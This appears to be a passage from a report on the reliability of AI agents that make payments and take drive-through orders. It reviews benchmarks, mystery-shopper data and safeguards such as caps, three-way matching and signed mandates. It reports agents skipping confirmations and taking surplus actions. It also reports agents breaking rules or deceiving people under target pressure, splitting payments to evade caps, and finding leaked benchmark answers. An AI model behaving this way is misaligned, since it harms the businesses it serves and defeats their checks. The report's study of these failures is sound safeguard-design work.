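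They call the deviation systematic, and every case followed the same shortcut, but it was rare in the better models. GPT-4.1 completed every payment and scored 99.96% for following the intended order. Each skipped confirmation lowers that run's score by 11.1 points, so GPT-4.1 must have skipped confirmation in only four or five of its 1,250 payment runs (0.3% to 0.4%).

At that rate, a test of 130 runs would more likely than not include no examples. Rabanser and colleagues argue that testing for rule violations could have revealed Operator's weakness before its release. That is plausible for a common fault, but a test of a few dozen tasks would probably miss an occasional one.

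The other eight models, including GPT-5.2, made no errors in 1,250 payment runs each. If the runs were independent, this would suggest an error rate below about 0.24%. The evidence is weaker than that, because each model handled only 250 different payment requests. The requests were also short and clear, with none of the part deliveries, similar company names and changed bank details that an invoice agent has to handle. The researchers also refined their prompts and routing rules using the same measure they reported, which could make the results look better than they should.

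Those refinements made a large difference to some models. Magistral, a model from the French company Mistral, completed 3.2% of payments in an earlier version of the system and 94.7% in the new one. The sample specification therefore lists versions of the prompts and tools as well as the model.

### Duplicates and other surplus actions

*Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (Yin, 2026) reports on an agent that transfers and trades cryptocurrency, built by Yin's company, Datumpont AI. From April 2026, the agent carried out 108 operations on eight blockchains, using the operator's own funds. Nobody can reverse an operation once the blockchain has recorded it.

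On 30 April, the agent made a scheduled purchase of bitcoin with 200 USDT (digital tokens worth about a dollar each). The purchase went through, but the payment software reported that it had failed. The agent tried again, and the second purchase went through three minutes later. In total, the agent spent 400 USDT instead of 200.

One duplicate in 108 operations is a rate of 0.9%, but this estimate is unreliable. Yin warns that the record is not an experiment, and that it probably undercounts some kinds of fault because early incidents resolved themselves before anyone examined them. The 108 also includes only operations that a blockchain or exchange accepted. The record is more useful for identifying the causes of faults, several of which were in ordinary software rather than the model. In one case, the agent sent the word "false" to indicate that the user had not confirmed a transaction,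 and the program treated it as confirmation.

Yin also lists the outcomes of 87 scheduled purchase runs. None produced a duplicate after Yin added a rule requiring the agent to check whether the first attempt went through before trying again. But only 28 runs ended in a purchase. The agent passed another 28 to a person, stopped on a software error in 21, and halted for safety reasons in ten.

In Yin's separate test of 60 difficult requests, a model's readiness to act affected its error rate. Without safeguards, Claude responded acceptably to about 10% of the requests, and the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 57%. Flash-Lite did better mainly because it declined to start a transaction in 46 of the 60 cases. Yin recorded only the first action each model tried to take, so the figures do not show how many transactions would have gone wrong.

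Toloka's July 2026 report *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* describes a similar problem in a newer model. Toloka, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on the same 711 business workflows. GPT-5.6 beat GPT-5.5 on most public agent tests but scored lower on these workflows in every matched configuration. Toloka then looked at the workflows that GPT-5.5 reliably passed and GPT-5.6 reliably failed. In two-thirds of those failures, GPT-5.6 either took an extra action, such as creating a duplicate record, or wrote a wrong value. It almost never failed to find the information it needed.

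The workflows are private, so outsiders cannot check the answer keys. If the result is right, a firm that upgrades to a model with better scores on public tests could find that its agent makes more duplicate payments.

### Breaking rules to meet a target

Some agents make a transaction correctly but break a rule to do so. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested eight models on 828 cases in which a business goal conflicts with a rule. The agents managed investments, quoted market prices, gave financial advice, set wages or ran an online platform. They could violate a rule by breaching a numerical limit, deceiving someone, discriminating or misusing private data. Across all cases, the models broke the rule in 8.5% to 40.6% of their actions.

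The researchers put pressure on the agent in three ways while keeping the decision and the rule the same. In some cases the agent had only a performance target, in others the user asked it to break the rule, and in the rest somebody else, such as a manager or client, pushed it to do so. The violation rates for five of the models were:

| Model | Target only | User asks for a violation | Somebody else pushes for one |
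|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 10.1% | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 11.3% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.8% | 30.9% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.0% | 30.4% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 43.1% | 48.1% |

One experiment limited how much of a risky asset an investment agent could hold. All eight models refused when the user asked outright to exceed the limit. When the agent had only a target for returns, two models exceeded the limit in 92% and 94% of their actions. A finance department could create similar pressure by telling an agent to take every early-payment discount, and the agent might then pay for goods that have not arrived.

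Every case behind these figures contains a conflict, so they are not error rates for ordinary transactions. To convert them, a firm would multiply by the share of its own transactions that contain a conflict. If one invoice in 100 contained one, and the agent broke the rule in 10% of those, violations would affect 0.1% of invoices. That is twice the limit in the sample specification, although many violations would cost nothing.

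Ling and colleagues also leave out cases in which the agent took no action. If an agent acted in 50 of 100 cases and broke the rule in ten, they would report a rate of 20%, not 10%. This stops an agent from looking safe by doing nothing, but it makes the rate harder to compare with a rate for all transactions. They used ordinary code to judge most cases and another model to judge three categories that depended on wording. The model's judgments matched those of human reviewers on 89% of a sample of 92.

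In a longer test, the agents made decisions over 30 periods while their targets got steadily harder to meet. Some that followed the rules at first later began to break them, which a short trial before launch would not reveal.

Aldasoro and Desai (2025) report better behaviour on simpler decisions in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper. They asked OpenAI's o3 to act as a bank's cash manager. In one scenario, it had $10 available, two $1 payments waiting, and a possible urgent $10 payment to come, and it sensibly delayed the small payments. Its answers varied slightly more between runs as the scenarios became more complicated. The agent mostly made recommendations in simplified situations, so the results give little indication of how often it would make a wrong payment in practice.

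Agents can also cause a loss together without any of them making an error. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated a bank whose 15 depositors were agents running on the same model. The bank would have survived if enough depositors had left their money in, but in 77% of runs it failed because too many withdrew to protect themselves. Each withdrawal was a valid transaction, so a limit on errors per transaction would not have prevented any of them. The researchers chose conditions in which a failure was possible, so the 77% does not predict how often real banks would fail.

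### Whether reliability lags behind capability

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents have become much more capable over two years but only slightly more reliable. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable. The distinction between capability and reliability matters most when nobody reviews the agent's work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably can be a useful assistant, but a firm could not let it make payments alone.

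However, the overall reliability score exaggerates the lag. It averages consistency, predictability and robustness but leaves out accuracy and safety. The weakest model on the tracker passed only 16.7% of its tasks but scored 0.92 for robustness and 0.72 for consistency, because both measures largely compare a model with itself. Later models therefore had little room to improve on robustness. Consistency also depends partly on whether the agent takes its steps in the same order each time, which doesn't matter to a supplier who receives the right amount.

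The share of runs with a rule violation, a more relevant measure for agents that handle money, fell from 64% for Claude 3 Haiku to 6% for GPT-5.5. This comparison overstates the progress because Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model even in 2024, but a tenfold fall is still a substantial improvement.

Flaws in the tests are another reason for doubt. Of the airline test's original 50 tasks, 24 contained errors. Princeton University's *Benchmark* lists problems including wrong passenger details in the answer key, past dates that made a request impossible, and answers that required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy. An agent that followed the policy would fail such a task.

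GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting passed 51.6% of runs on all 50 tasks in Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*. It passed 67.7% on the 26 sound tasks in *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Using only the sound tasks lowered the same model's measured failure rate from 48% to 32%.

Other flaws made agents look better than they were. The Princeton group found that agents could find the GAIA answers in a file on the test computer or in online copies of the test. It blocked both routes before publishing its final results. Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* also explains that the group withdrew results for one agent design because its worked examples included tasks from the test. Separately, an error in the original consistency formula, since corrected, gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results.

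The airline test may also have stopped distinguishing between good models. OpenRouter, which gives customers access to models from many companies, runs a successor to it. OpenRouter's *Benchmarks* lists 142 models on the successor. According to OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, an older model, GPT-5.1, still had the highest score on 20 November 2026, at 80.0%. It seems more likely that many of the remaining failures come from the test than that agents have stopped getting better at airline customer service, given how many faulty tasks the original contained. OpenRouter uses the test to compare the companies that host the models, not to measure what the models can do.

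Rabanser and colleagues argue that the classical definition of reliability requires a clear meaning of failure, a known mix of requests and stable operating conditions, and that general-purpose agents have none of these. They therefore do not present their scores as failure probabilities. Their objection is weaker for invoices, where a firm can specify all three.

Agents charged wrong amounts, skipped confirmations and repeated actions often enough that these errors appeared in small tests, so a firm should expect all three. But the tests are too small to show whether an agent makes one wrong payment in 200 or one in 20,000, and the models tested are older than the best ones now available. None of the studies counted wrong payments among a company's real supplier invoices, and a firm would need that figure to check an agent against its error limit.

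## What drive-through voice ordering has shown

Unlike the invoice tests, drive-through voice ordering involves real customers, and outsiders check the results. A customer speaks to an AI system at the menu board, the system enters the order, and staff prepare the food and hand it over. Bojangles, a US chicken chain, takes more than a million orders a week this way, according to QSR Web's *Bojangles extends AI drive-thru partnership as Bo-Linda tops 1M weekly orders* (2026). Mystery shoppers who visited restaurants with voice AI in summer 2026 found that about one order in 11 was wrong, roughly the same rate as at drive-throughs in general.

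The technology is still uncommon outside the big chains. The National Restaurant Association reported in February 2026 that only 6% of US restaurants use AI for customer orders, according to Restaurant Dive.

### From speech recognition to language models

McDonald's ran the first large test. It bought the AI company Apprente in 2019 to speed up order-taking, as Fortune (2024) recounts, and later worked with IBM. Speech systems of that generation generally matched what they heard against menu items and phrases that developers had prepared, so an unexpected wording could confuse them. In June 2021 McDonald's chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, told investors that the system got about 85% of orders right at ten Chicago restaurants, and that staff had to help with about one order in five. McDonald's extended the test to more than 100 restaurants and ended it in 2024. By then it had attracted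 attention for viral videos of botched orders, according to Sataua (2026), in *Who's taking your fast food order?*

Wendy's started with a large language model, which can interpret wording that nobody anticipated. Its system, FreshAI, runs on a Google model and has to recognise that a customer who asks for a milkshake wants a Frosty, the chain's frozen dessert. Kell (2024) interviewed the executive in charge for *Inside Wendy's drive-thru AI that makes ordering fast food even faster*. Wendy's opened the first site in June 2023 and tested the system only there for a long time, while its team spent thousands of hours in the dining room talking to staff and customers. By October 2024 the system was in 36 of the chain's more than 7,000 restaurants.

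Taco Bell had voice AI in more than 100 restaurants by July 2024 and planned to add it to hundreds more by the end of that year, according to Morris (2024), in *Taco Bell is bringing AI to hundreds of drive-thrus nationwide*. By August 2025 about 500 restaurants had it, but customers had complained about glitches, and pranksters had placed orders such as 18,000 cups of water. Dane Mathews, the chain's technology chief, said it was reconsidering which tasks to give to AI and which to staff, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Finds Voice AI Still Needs a Human Touch*.

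Less than a year later, Taco Bell had voice AI from a company called Omilia in over 890 restaurants across 38 states (Revell, 2026, *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*). Omilia uses its own small language models, which it says it has tuned for the noise of a drive-through lane. Restaurant Dive links the earlier customer complaints to different software, which Taco Bell's parent company, Yum, developed with the chipmaker Nvidia, so the expansion does not show that Taco Bell fixed that system.

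A chain can also expand voice ordering for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Omilia reported early signs of lower staff turnover at the Taco Bell restaurants with its system, and sales at least as good as elsewhere, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026). Taking orders over a headset while cars queue is an unpopular job. A restaurant might reasonably accept a few more wrong orders if its staff stay longer.

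Checkers and Rally's, two burger chains under one owner, take 1.1 million orders a month by voice AI and plan to have it at more than 360 drive-throughs by the end of March 2027. The share of orders that need help from staff has halved since January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). That is good progress, but it could be a fall from 40% to 20% or from 4% to 2%, which would have very different effects on staffing.

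McDonald's plans to return in 2027 with ArchIQ, a system that takes orders, tracks stock and checks bags before they leave the window. The company says its voice agent, Archy, is more than 90% accurate, but nobody has audited that figure, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026). Chick-fil-A has decided to keep having people take orders, mainly because its chief executive considers the conversation part of the service.

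### Presto's off-site workers

The most serious dispute about a drive-through system was over how much of the work people did. Presto Automation, which sold a voice-ordering product to US burger chains including Carl's Jr., advertised that the product could take more than 95% of orders without human intervention. In December 2023 Bloomberg reported that off-site workers, in countries such as the Philippines, were helping with more than 70% of orders. By then Presto had changed its wording to refer to intervention by restaurant staff.

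In January 2025 the SEC, the US securities regulator, found that Presto had misled investors about its voice ordering product and ordered the company to stop violating the law. Presto had claimed that the product eliminated the need for human order-taking, but most orders through the version it built itself needed human help. Before building that version, Presto had used another company's speech technology without disclosing this.

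A restaurant manager could have watched this system all day and seen very few mistakes. Suppose the off-site workers helped with 70% of orders and had to correct a third of those. On its own, the AI would have got at least 23% of orders wrong, but the manager would have seen only the errors the workers missed. The product might still have been worth buying, because the customer got the right food and the restaurant needed fewer staff. But the low error rate the manager saw depended on workers the restaurant did not employ, and it could have risen sharply if Presto had cut their number to save money.

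A buyer of a payment agent should therefore ask the vendor how many people review transactions, including people outside the buyer's company. Otherwise the buyer could measure a low error rate during a trial, when the vendor has good reason to check the work closely, and a higher one after signing the contract.

### What mystery shoppers found

The best independent evidence comes from Intouch Insight, a company that sends paid shoppers to restaurants. They order like ordinary customers and record what they receive. The company sells this service to restaurant chains, but it has no obvious reason to favour AI over staff. Each of its three main studies of voice AI covered 40 visits to each of three chains:

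| Visits to AI restaurants | Correct orders | 95% confidence interval | Correct orders in the comparison study |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 83% | 76% to 89% | 89% (summer 2024) |
| June to July 2025 | 82.5% | 75% to 88% | 87% |
| June to July 2026 | 90.8% | 84% to 95% | 89.3% |

The January results are from Intouch Insight's *Emerging Experiences* (2025), and the summer results are from its *Drive-Thru Study* (2025) and *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026). The intervals are based on the number of visits. The 2026 figure of 90.8% represents 109 correct orders out of 120, which a system with a true accuracy anywhere from 84% to 95% could quite easily have produced.

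Accuracy at voice AI restaurants probably improved between 2025 and 2026. The measured difference is 8.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 17. The evidence that they now do better than staff is much weaker. Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study 2026* (2026) describes AI locations as trailing on accuracy in 2025 and leading in 2026, but a lead of 1.5 points on 120 visits could easily be due to chance. Confirming a difference that small would take several thousand visits to each kind of restaurant.

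The comparison is also uneven because the 2026 AI visits were to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's, while the 89.3% average covers 13 chains. Those 13 chains include Starbucks, which got 96% of orders right. Shoppers visited the coffee chains only at breakfast, when accuracy is highest.

Unlike the later studies, the 2024 study suggested that AI took orders more accurately than average. According to Intouch Insight, orders were right 95% of the time when shoppers believed they were talking to AI, against 89% overall. The later studies are better evidence because they were done at restaurants known or reported to use voice AI, while the 2024 finding depends on shoppers' guesses about who or what had served them.

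Restaurant staff set a fairly low standard for accuracy. Between 84% and 89% of orders in the annual study were correct each year from 2018 to 2025. In 2025, accuracy ranged from 79% at KFC to 96% at the coffee chain Dutch Bros. Fortune (2025) gives six-year averages of 92% for Chick-fil-A, 88% for Burger King and McDonald's, and 81% for KFC. A voice system that gets one order in ten wrong is therefore about as accurate as the staff it replaces, although the same error rate would be alarming in an accounts department.

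### Errors in the kitchen

For these figures, shoppers answered yes or no to whether the restaurant had filled their order correctly and completely, including special requests. If the AI enters a burger without onions and the cook adds onions anyway, the order counts as wrong, so the figures do not measure how well an AI system understands speech.

The accuracy that a shopper sees is roughly the product of two rates:

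correct as received = correct as entered × correct as prepared

If the kitchen and packing staff get 97% of orders right, the 90.8% from 2026 implies that about 94% of orders were right when they reached the kitchen. If they get 93% right, it implies about 98%. Nobody has published the kitchen's share of the errors for these restaurants, so either figure is possible.

In the January 2025 study, shoppers also placed customised orders through the mobile apps of Dutch Bros, Chipotle and Wingstop, where no one has to understand speech. They received the right order 90% of the time. Most of the errors presumably happened in the kitchen or at the counter, although one app user in ten also reported a glitch while ordering. The error rate with voice AI was about seven percentage points higher in January 2025, but by summer 2026 restaurants using it were as accurate as the apps had been. The comparison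 is rough because the chains were different and the samples small, but it suggests that a better voice system could not raise accuracy much above 90% unless the kitchens improved too.

Special requests account for many of the errors made by both people and AI. In the 2026 study, 43% of wrong orders across all chains involved a customisation the restaurant got wrong, and 13% lacked a sauce or other condiment the shopper had asked for. In the summer 2025 visits to AI restaurants, customisation accounted for 62% of wrong orders. January's shoppers were told to customise every order, which probably made their orders harder to get right than those on an average day.

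ArchIQ's bag check can catch only the kitchen's mistakes, such as leaving out fries that are on the order. If the AI enters fries when the customer asked for chili, a bag with fries will match the order and pass the check. Similarly, a payment system that compares each payment with the agent's own draft will miss errors in the draft.

### How many orders the AI finishes

In 2026 the AI took at least part of the order on 92 of the 120 visits and the whole order on 77. On the other 28 visits it took none of the order, even though people had reported that the restaurant was using voice AI. Staff may have switched it off, or the reports may have been out of date.

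The 90.8% accuracy must cover all 120 visits, including the 28 in which people took the whole order, because it matches 109 out of 120 but no whole number out of 92 or 77. If all 11 wrong orders were among the 77 that the AI completed alone, its accuracy on those orders was 86%, and if none were, it was 100%. If the orders that people took or finished were 95% correct, as in the previous year's handovers, the AI's accuracy would be about 88%.

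The trend in completed orders also depends on the denominator:

| Visits | AI finished the order | Staff stepped in | Other visits | Finished, share of all visits | Finished, share of orders the AI took part in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 89 | 26 | 5 | 74% | 77% |
| June to July 2025 | About 86 | About 25 | About 9 | 72% | 77% |
| June to July 2026 | 77 | 15 | 28 | 64% | 84% |

The AI's completion rate fell from 2025 to 2026 by one measure and rose by the other. The rate among orders the AI took part in is the better measure of the software. The rate among all visits is closer to what a manager needs for planning shifts, because someone has to take orders whenever the AI is off.

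PYMNTS reports that AI completed 40% of orders without employee intervention at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's, double the previous year's rate, and credits *QSR Magazine*'s 2026 report on drive-throughs. The Intouch Insight study covered the same chains, but its counts give a rate of 64% (77 of 120) or 84% (77 of 92). The implied previous rate of 20% also conflicts with the 72% that Intouch Insight published for 2025.

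One plausible explanation is that the 40% counts only a narrower group of orders, since Intouch Insight's full study distinguishes "automation" from "true AI ordering". Another is that somebody confused completed orders with interventions, since the implied 20% for 2025 is close to the 21% of orders that staff took over that year. The counts of 77 and 92 are safer to use because they come directly from the company that made the visits.

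### Completion rates and accuracy

Bojangles shows how far a completion rate can be from an accuracy rate. The chain and its supplier, Hi Auto, put the system's "success rate" at 98%. In the January 2025 visits, Bojangles had by far the fewest interventions and the lowest accuracy:

| Chain, 40 visits each | Orders in which staff stepped in | Correct orders |
|---|---|---|
| Bojangles | 3% | 78% |
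| Taco Bell | 30% | 93% |
| Wendy's | 33% | 80% |

The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion* presents the 3% intervention rate as a sign that Hi Auto's product is more mature than its rivals, and omits the accuracy figures. At that rate, the AI completed about 97% of its orders without staff, which is close to the company's "success rate" of 98%. That success rate therefore probably counts every order the AI finished without staff, including any it got wrong.

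Kitchen mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the AI had entered 98% of orders correctly, the kitchens would have had to get about one in five of those wrong to bring the result down to 78%. But the sample was only 40 orders, 31 of them correct, so the true accuracy could have been as high as 88%. Bojangles has also had almost two years since then to improve the system.

In the summer 2025 study, orders that staff took over from the AI were right 95% of the time, compared with 81% for orders the AI handled alone. Staff most often stepped in because the AI could not handle a special request, answer a question or deal with an item that had run out, so the orders they took over were probably harder. The 95% is based on only about 25 orders, and one more mistake would have lowered it by about four points.

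Those takeovers reduced the error rate that customers experienced. If all of those orders would otherwise have gone wrong, the error rate without takeovers would have been about 37% of the orders the AI took part in, including kitchen mistakes. The real figure was lower, because the AI would eventually have got some of them right. But a chain that removed the staff with headsets because only 17.5% of orders were wrong would soon see more errors.

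Customers correct the AI too. In summer 2025, 34% of shoppers at AI restaurants had to repeat part of their order, compared with 22% across the main study. In 2026 the share at AI restaurants was still nearly three in ten. A misheard item that the customer immediately corrects appears in neither the accuracy figure nor the intervention rate, but it is still a raw error. An agent that reads emailed invoices has no customer to correct its errors.

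### Absurd quantities and read-backs

The order for 18,000 cups of water is the best-known drive-through failure and among the easiest to prevent. A person would have recognised it as a joke, but a maximum quantity for each item would also have stopped it.

A quantity limit would have been less useful in the January 2025 study, where an AI order-taker added five salads to a shopper's order. Some customers do want five salads, so a restaurant cannot set the maximum at four. The safeguard in this case was the shopper, who noticed the mistake in time and spoke up. An employee then confirmed that the order was for one of each item.

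Restaurants help customers notice mistakes by reading the order back or displaying it on a screen. In the 2026 main study, shoppers encountered one or the other on 85.3% of visits, and an order screen on 44.4%. Intouch Insight recommends that chains improve this confirmation step to make orders more accurate. With an AI system, reading back every order takes little effort.

The evidence that reading orders back works is weaker than the recommendation suggests. In one study, most visits included a confirmation, but more than one order in ten was still wrong. A read-back happens before anyone cooks the food, so it cannot catch kitchen mistakes, and customers do not always listen. One shopper at an AI restaurant in 2026 wanted chili as the side of a combo meal, but the AI apparently defaulted to fries. The shopper paid for an extra side and took both home. A trial comparing restaurants that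 confirm every order with restaurants that do not would show how many such errors a read-back prevents.

A read-back is also useless if the customer's correction doesn't change the order. Alex Susskind, a Cornell professor who studies restaurant technology, told Sataua about phoning a pizzeria to order one pizza, half pepperoni and half plain cheese. The AI assistant kept treating the order as two pizzas, however often he corrected it. He had no easy way to reach a person, so he went to the restaurant, where staff told him the system had a bug.

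### How far this carries over to payments

Restaurants can operate with about 10% of orders wrong because each mistake is cheap and easy to fix. The customer usually finds it within minutes, knows what they ordered, and can ask for the right item at the window. The break-even error rate should apply only to errors that the AI adds, and staff make about as many errors as the AI does. The chains are therefore not necessarily losing money on voice AI, even though its error rate is about twice the 5% break-even for a drive-through order in the earlier worked example.

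At the same 9.2% error rate, a company that pays 10,000 invoices a month would make 920 wrong payments, while the sample specification allows five. That rate is also about six times Visa's limit for merchants. Drive-throughs stay below that limit partly because customers who get the wrong sandwich ask for another one instead of disputing the charge.

Many customers do not seem to mind wrong orders much. In summer 2025, 97% of mystery shoppers at restaurants with AI ordering were satisfied with the service, although 21 of the 120 had received a wrong order. At most four shoppers were dissatisfied, so at least 17 of those 21 were satisfied anyway. Intouch Insight attributes this to speed and novelty. Mystery shoppers are also reimbursed for the food, so ordinary customers might be less forgiving. The result suggests that user satisfaction is a poor test of whether an agent handles payments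 correctly. A finance team could be happy with a fast agent for months before an auditor found the wrong payments.

Some of these safeguards carry over to payments better than others. A maximum quantity can become a maximum payment. A read-back suits a shopping agent, because its owner knows what they want and can reject a wrong order. It is less useful for an invoice, because a bookkeeper who hears "$42,000 to the packaging supplier" has to look up the purchase order to know whether the amount is right. Live takeover carries over least well. A restaurant worker with a headset can hear an order go wrong and interrupt, but nobody in an accounts department is monitoring the agent as it reads an invoice.

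A company can trace payment errors more easily than a restaurant can trace mistakes in its orders, because a bank normally carries out a payment order as written, while a cook may add onions by mistake. Nearly all payment errors will therefore come from the agent, the supplier's paperwork or the company's own records.

Restaurants' high order volume makes their error rates much easier to measure. If Bojangles had people check one order in every 1,000 against a recording of the customer and the contents of the bag, it would collect about 1,000 results a week. At an error rate near 10%, it could estimate the week's rate to within about two percentage points. The café chain would find only about six errors a year with an agent exactly at the 0.05% limit, even if staff checked every payment.

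## Reducing errors with fixed checks and repeated runs

A firm can catch many of an invoice agent's mistakes with fixed checks before the money leaves. It can also run the model several times and compare the answers. Both methods can remove most errors, but they are easy to overrate because people usually estimate their benefit as if safeguards failed independently, and safeguards often fail for the same reason.

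### What each check stops

For the café chain's purchases and invoices, the main checks and their gaps are:

| Check | What it stops | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap of $10,000 | $4,200 misread as $42,000 | $4,200 misread as $4,900 |
| Approved payee list | Payment to an unknown account | Payment to the wrong approved supplier |
| Matching invoice, order and delivery | Wrong price or quantity, goods that never arrived | An order that was wrong from the start |
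| Duplicate detection | A second payment for the same invoice number | The same bill under a new number |
| Signed mandate | A purchase outside the buyer's signed limits | A plausible wrong item within those limits |
| Values stored outside the model | An account number that the model garbles | A number that was wrong when somebody stored it |
| Delayed release | Errors that somebody finds during the delay | Errors that nobody looks for |
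| Reversal | Nothing, but it may recover the money | Payments to recipients who have spent the money |

An agent can get around a cap on single payments by splitting a $12,000 invoice into two payments of $6,000. In Davidovic and Tourpe's proposed framework, the layer of fixed rules either rejects a payment that fails a check or sends it back to the agent for revision. Sending it back makes sense if the agent misread the invoice and can read it again. But an agent under pressure to pay every invoice on time might change the payment just enough to pass. A daily cap on the total paid to each supplier would stop the agent from splitting the invoice this way.

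Caps for each supplier can also add up to a large total. With 100 approved suppliers and a daily cap of $10,000 each, an agent could spend $1 million in a day. Dakota, a payment software vendor, requires an overall ceiling before a customer can add a payee to an agent's permissions, because each new payee would otherwise raise the total the agent could spend.

Matching is the most detailed check on what the firm bought. In the full version, which accountants call three-way matching, software compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of what arrived. This stops the payment if the chain ordered small cups and the supplier billed for large ones, but the payment goes through if the agent ordered large cups by mistake, because all three documents agree. Rent and electricity bills usually have no purchase order to match. Firms also tend to allow small differences so that rounding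 and freight charges do not hold up every invoice, and a 2% tolerance on a $4,200 invoice lets an $84 overcharge pass.

Duplicate detection involves a similar compromise. An exact comparison of invoice numbers treats "INV-1047" and "1047" as different invoices. A looser rule might hold any second payment of the same amount to the same supplier within 30 days, which catches that pair but also holds payments for a regular weekly delivery.

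How long the software keeps a record of each request also matters. Yin's cryptocurrency system detects a repeated request only if an identical copy arrives within 30 seconds. The duplicate bitcoin purchase in Yin's records came three minutes after the first, so this filter would have missed it. A finance department has little reason to use such a short window, since it can keep every invoice number permanently.

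### Keeping payment details outside the model

A model that copies a bank account number from one step to the next can change a digit. Ordinary software can prevent this by storing the number and supplying it when needed. *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (Chua, Huang and Wang, 2026) presents an early version of the simulated payment system in which some models later skipped confirmations. When the system needs a card number, it pauses to ask the user, then checks the number and stores it in a variable. Later steps fetch the number from that variable, so no model has to repeat it.

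In Chua and colleagues' system, the critical information is safe from tampering and hallucination at most after the system has stored it, although their conclusion does not include this limit. Their check on card numbers, the Luhn checksum, catches any single wrong digit and most swaps of neighbouring digits, but it accepts another person's valid card. The model also still chooses which task to start. GPT-4.1 completed all 250 simulated payments, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B completed 4%, mostly because it never started the right task.

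To pay an invoice, the agent could give only the supplier's ID number, and ordinary code could look up the bank account. The agent could still choose the wrong supplier, but it could not invent an account. The amount is harder to protect because the model usually has to read it from the invoice. If there is a purchase order, code can take the expected amount from that instead.

Yin goes further and proves that in a system with seven such safeguards, each session either carries out the exact transaction in the preview once or does nothing. The proof assumes that the checking code works and that outside data is accurate. It does not cover whether the preview matches what the user wanted. A person who reads the preview can judge that, but when an agent works alone, nobody is there to do so. In Yin's example, a user tells an agent to send one unit and the agent prepares a transfer of ten. The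 payment goes through because the agent has permission to make transfers.

### Signed purchase mandates

A mandate is a digitally signed record of what a buyer has authorised. The best-known mandate system for agents is the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2. According to its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, each purchase has a Checkout Mandate for the items and a Payment Mandate for the money. If the buyer is present, they see the final basket and sign it. Otherwise, the buyer signs a set of limits in advance, and the agent later signs a specific purchase with its own key. The seller and the payment companies then check that purchase against the limits.

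The protocol treats an agent as a potential attacker. Only ordinary code may make these comparisons, and a language model may not control the screen where the buyer signs. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, which connects the protocol to Google's shopping standard, also requires the seller to sign the price and the items. If an agent changed the price between the basket and the payment, the signatures would no longer match.

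AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the payment limits a buyer can set, including a range of amounts, permitted payees, a total budget and a range of dates. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* adds limits on merchants and items. Suppose a café owner authorises up to $500 of cups from the packaging supplier, and the agent orders $480 of large cups when the owner wanted small ones. Every signature is valid and the purchase is within the limits. A mandate that named the exact product would stop the order, but the owner would have to choose the product first, which is part of the agent's job.

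Under AP2, the agent also works out what the buyer wants and drafts the mandate, which the buyer then signs on the trusted screen. If the draft says "large cups" and the buyer signs without reading closely, the buyer has authorized the agent's mistake.

A program can enforce a maximum payment by checking each payment on its own, but to enforce a budget it has to keep a record of all earlier payments. Mandate-checking software from Farigate, a small vendor, records limits on budgets and repeat purchases but does not yet enforce them. With a checker like that, an agent with a $1,000 budget and a $100 limit per payment could keep making $100 payments after the budget ran out.

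A program can also confuse dollars with cents. AP2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, and one of its examples uses 20000 to mean $200. Another example gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A program that read 20000 as dollars would accept payments up to 100 times the maximum the buyer had approved. A firm should therefore test a cap by attempting a payment slightly above it.

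Mandates also help after something goes wrong, because together with the receipts they show what each party saw and approved. EMVCo, the standards body for card payments, is developing a way for merchants, banks and card networks to see what a consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Better records would help settle who pays for a mistake, though not always in the buyer's favour. In the large-cups example, they would show that the agent stayed within the owner's limits.

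### Delaying and reversing payments

Delaying a payment leaves time for other checks. If the café chain approves payments on Monday and releases them on Tuesday, it can use the time to confirm new bank details by phone or compare the whole batch with the approved invoices. A one-day delay does little harm when an invoice is due in 30 days. But the delay only helps if someone uses it to run checks, and an agent buying a concert ticket may lose the ticket while it waits.

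The payment system determines how a firm can correct a mistaken payment after sending it. On the US ACH network, a business can send a reversal within five banking days for errors such as a duplicate, a wrong amount or a wrong recipient. The reversal may fail if the recipient has already spent the money. Instant payments settle within seconds and are generally final, so the sender has to ask for the money back. An agent that pays suppliers on 30-day terms rarely needs that speed, so a firm could reserve instant payments for cases that a person approves.

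Reversing a mistaken payment reduces the cost of the error but not the error rate. A firm that recovers a duplicate payment should still count it as an error, because next time the same fault could send money to someone who keeps it.

### Multiplying the layers

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 invoices a month with a raw error rate of 2%, and its fixed checks together miss one error in ten:

residual error rate = 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 0.2%

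The agent makes 200 errors, the checks stop 180, and 20 wrong payments settle. That error rate is four times the sample specification's 0.05% limit. To meet the limit, the checks could miss at most one error in 40.

A second layer that missed a quarter of the remaining errors would bring the rate down to exactly 0.05%. For two layers, the calculation is:

residual error rate = raw error rate × m₁ × m₂

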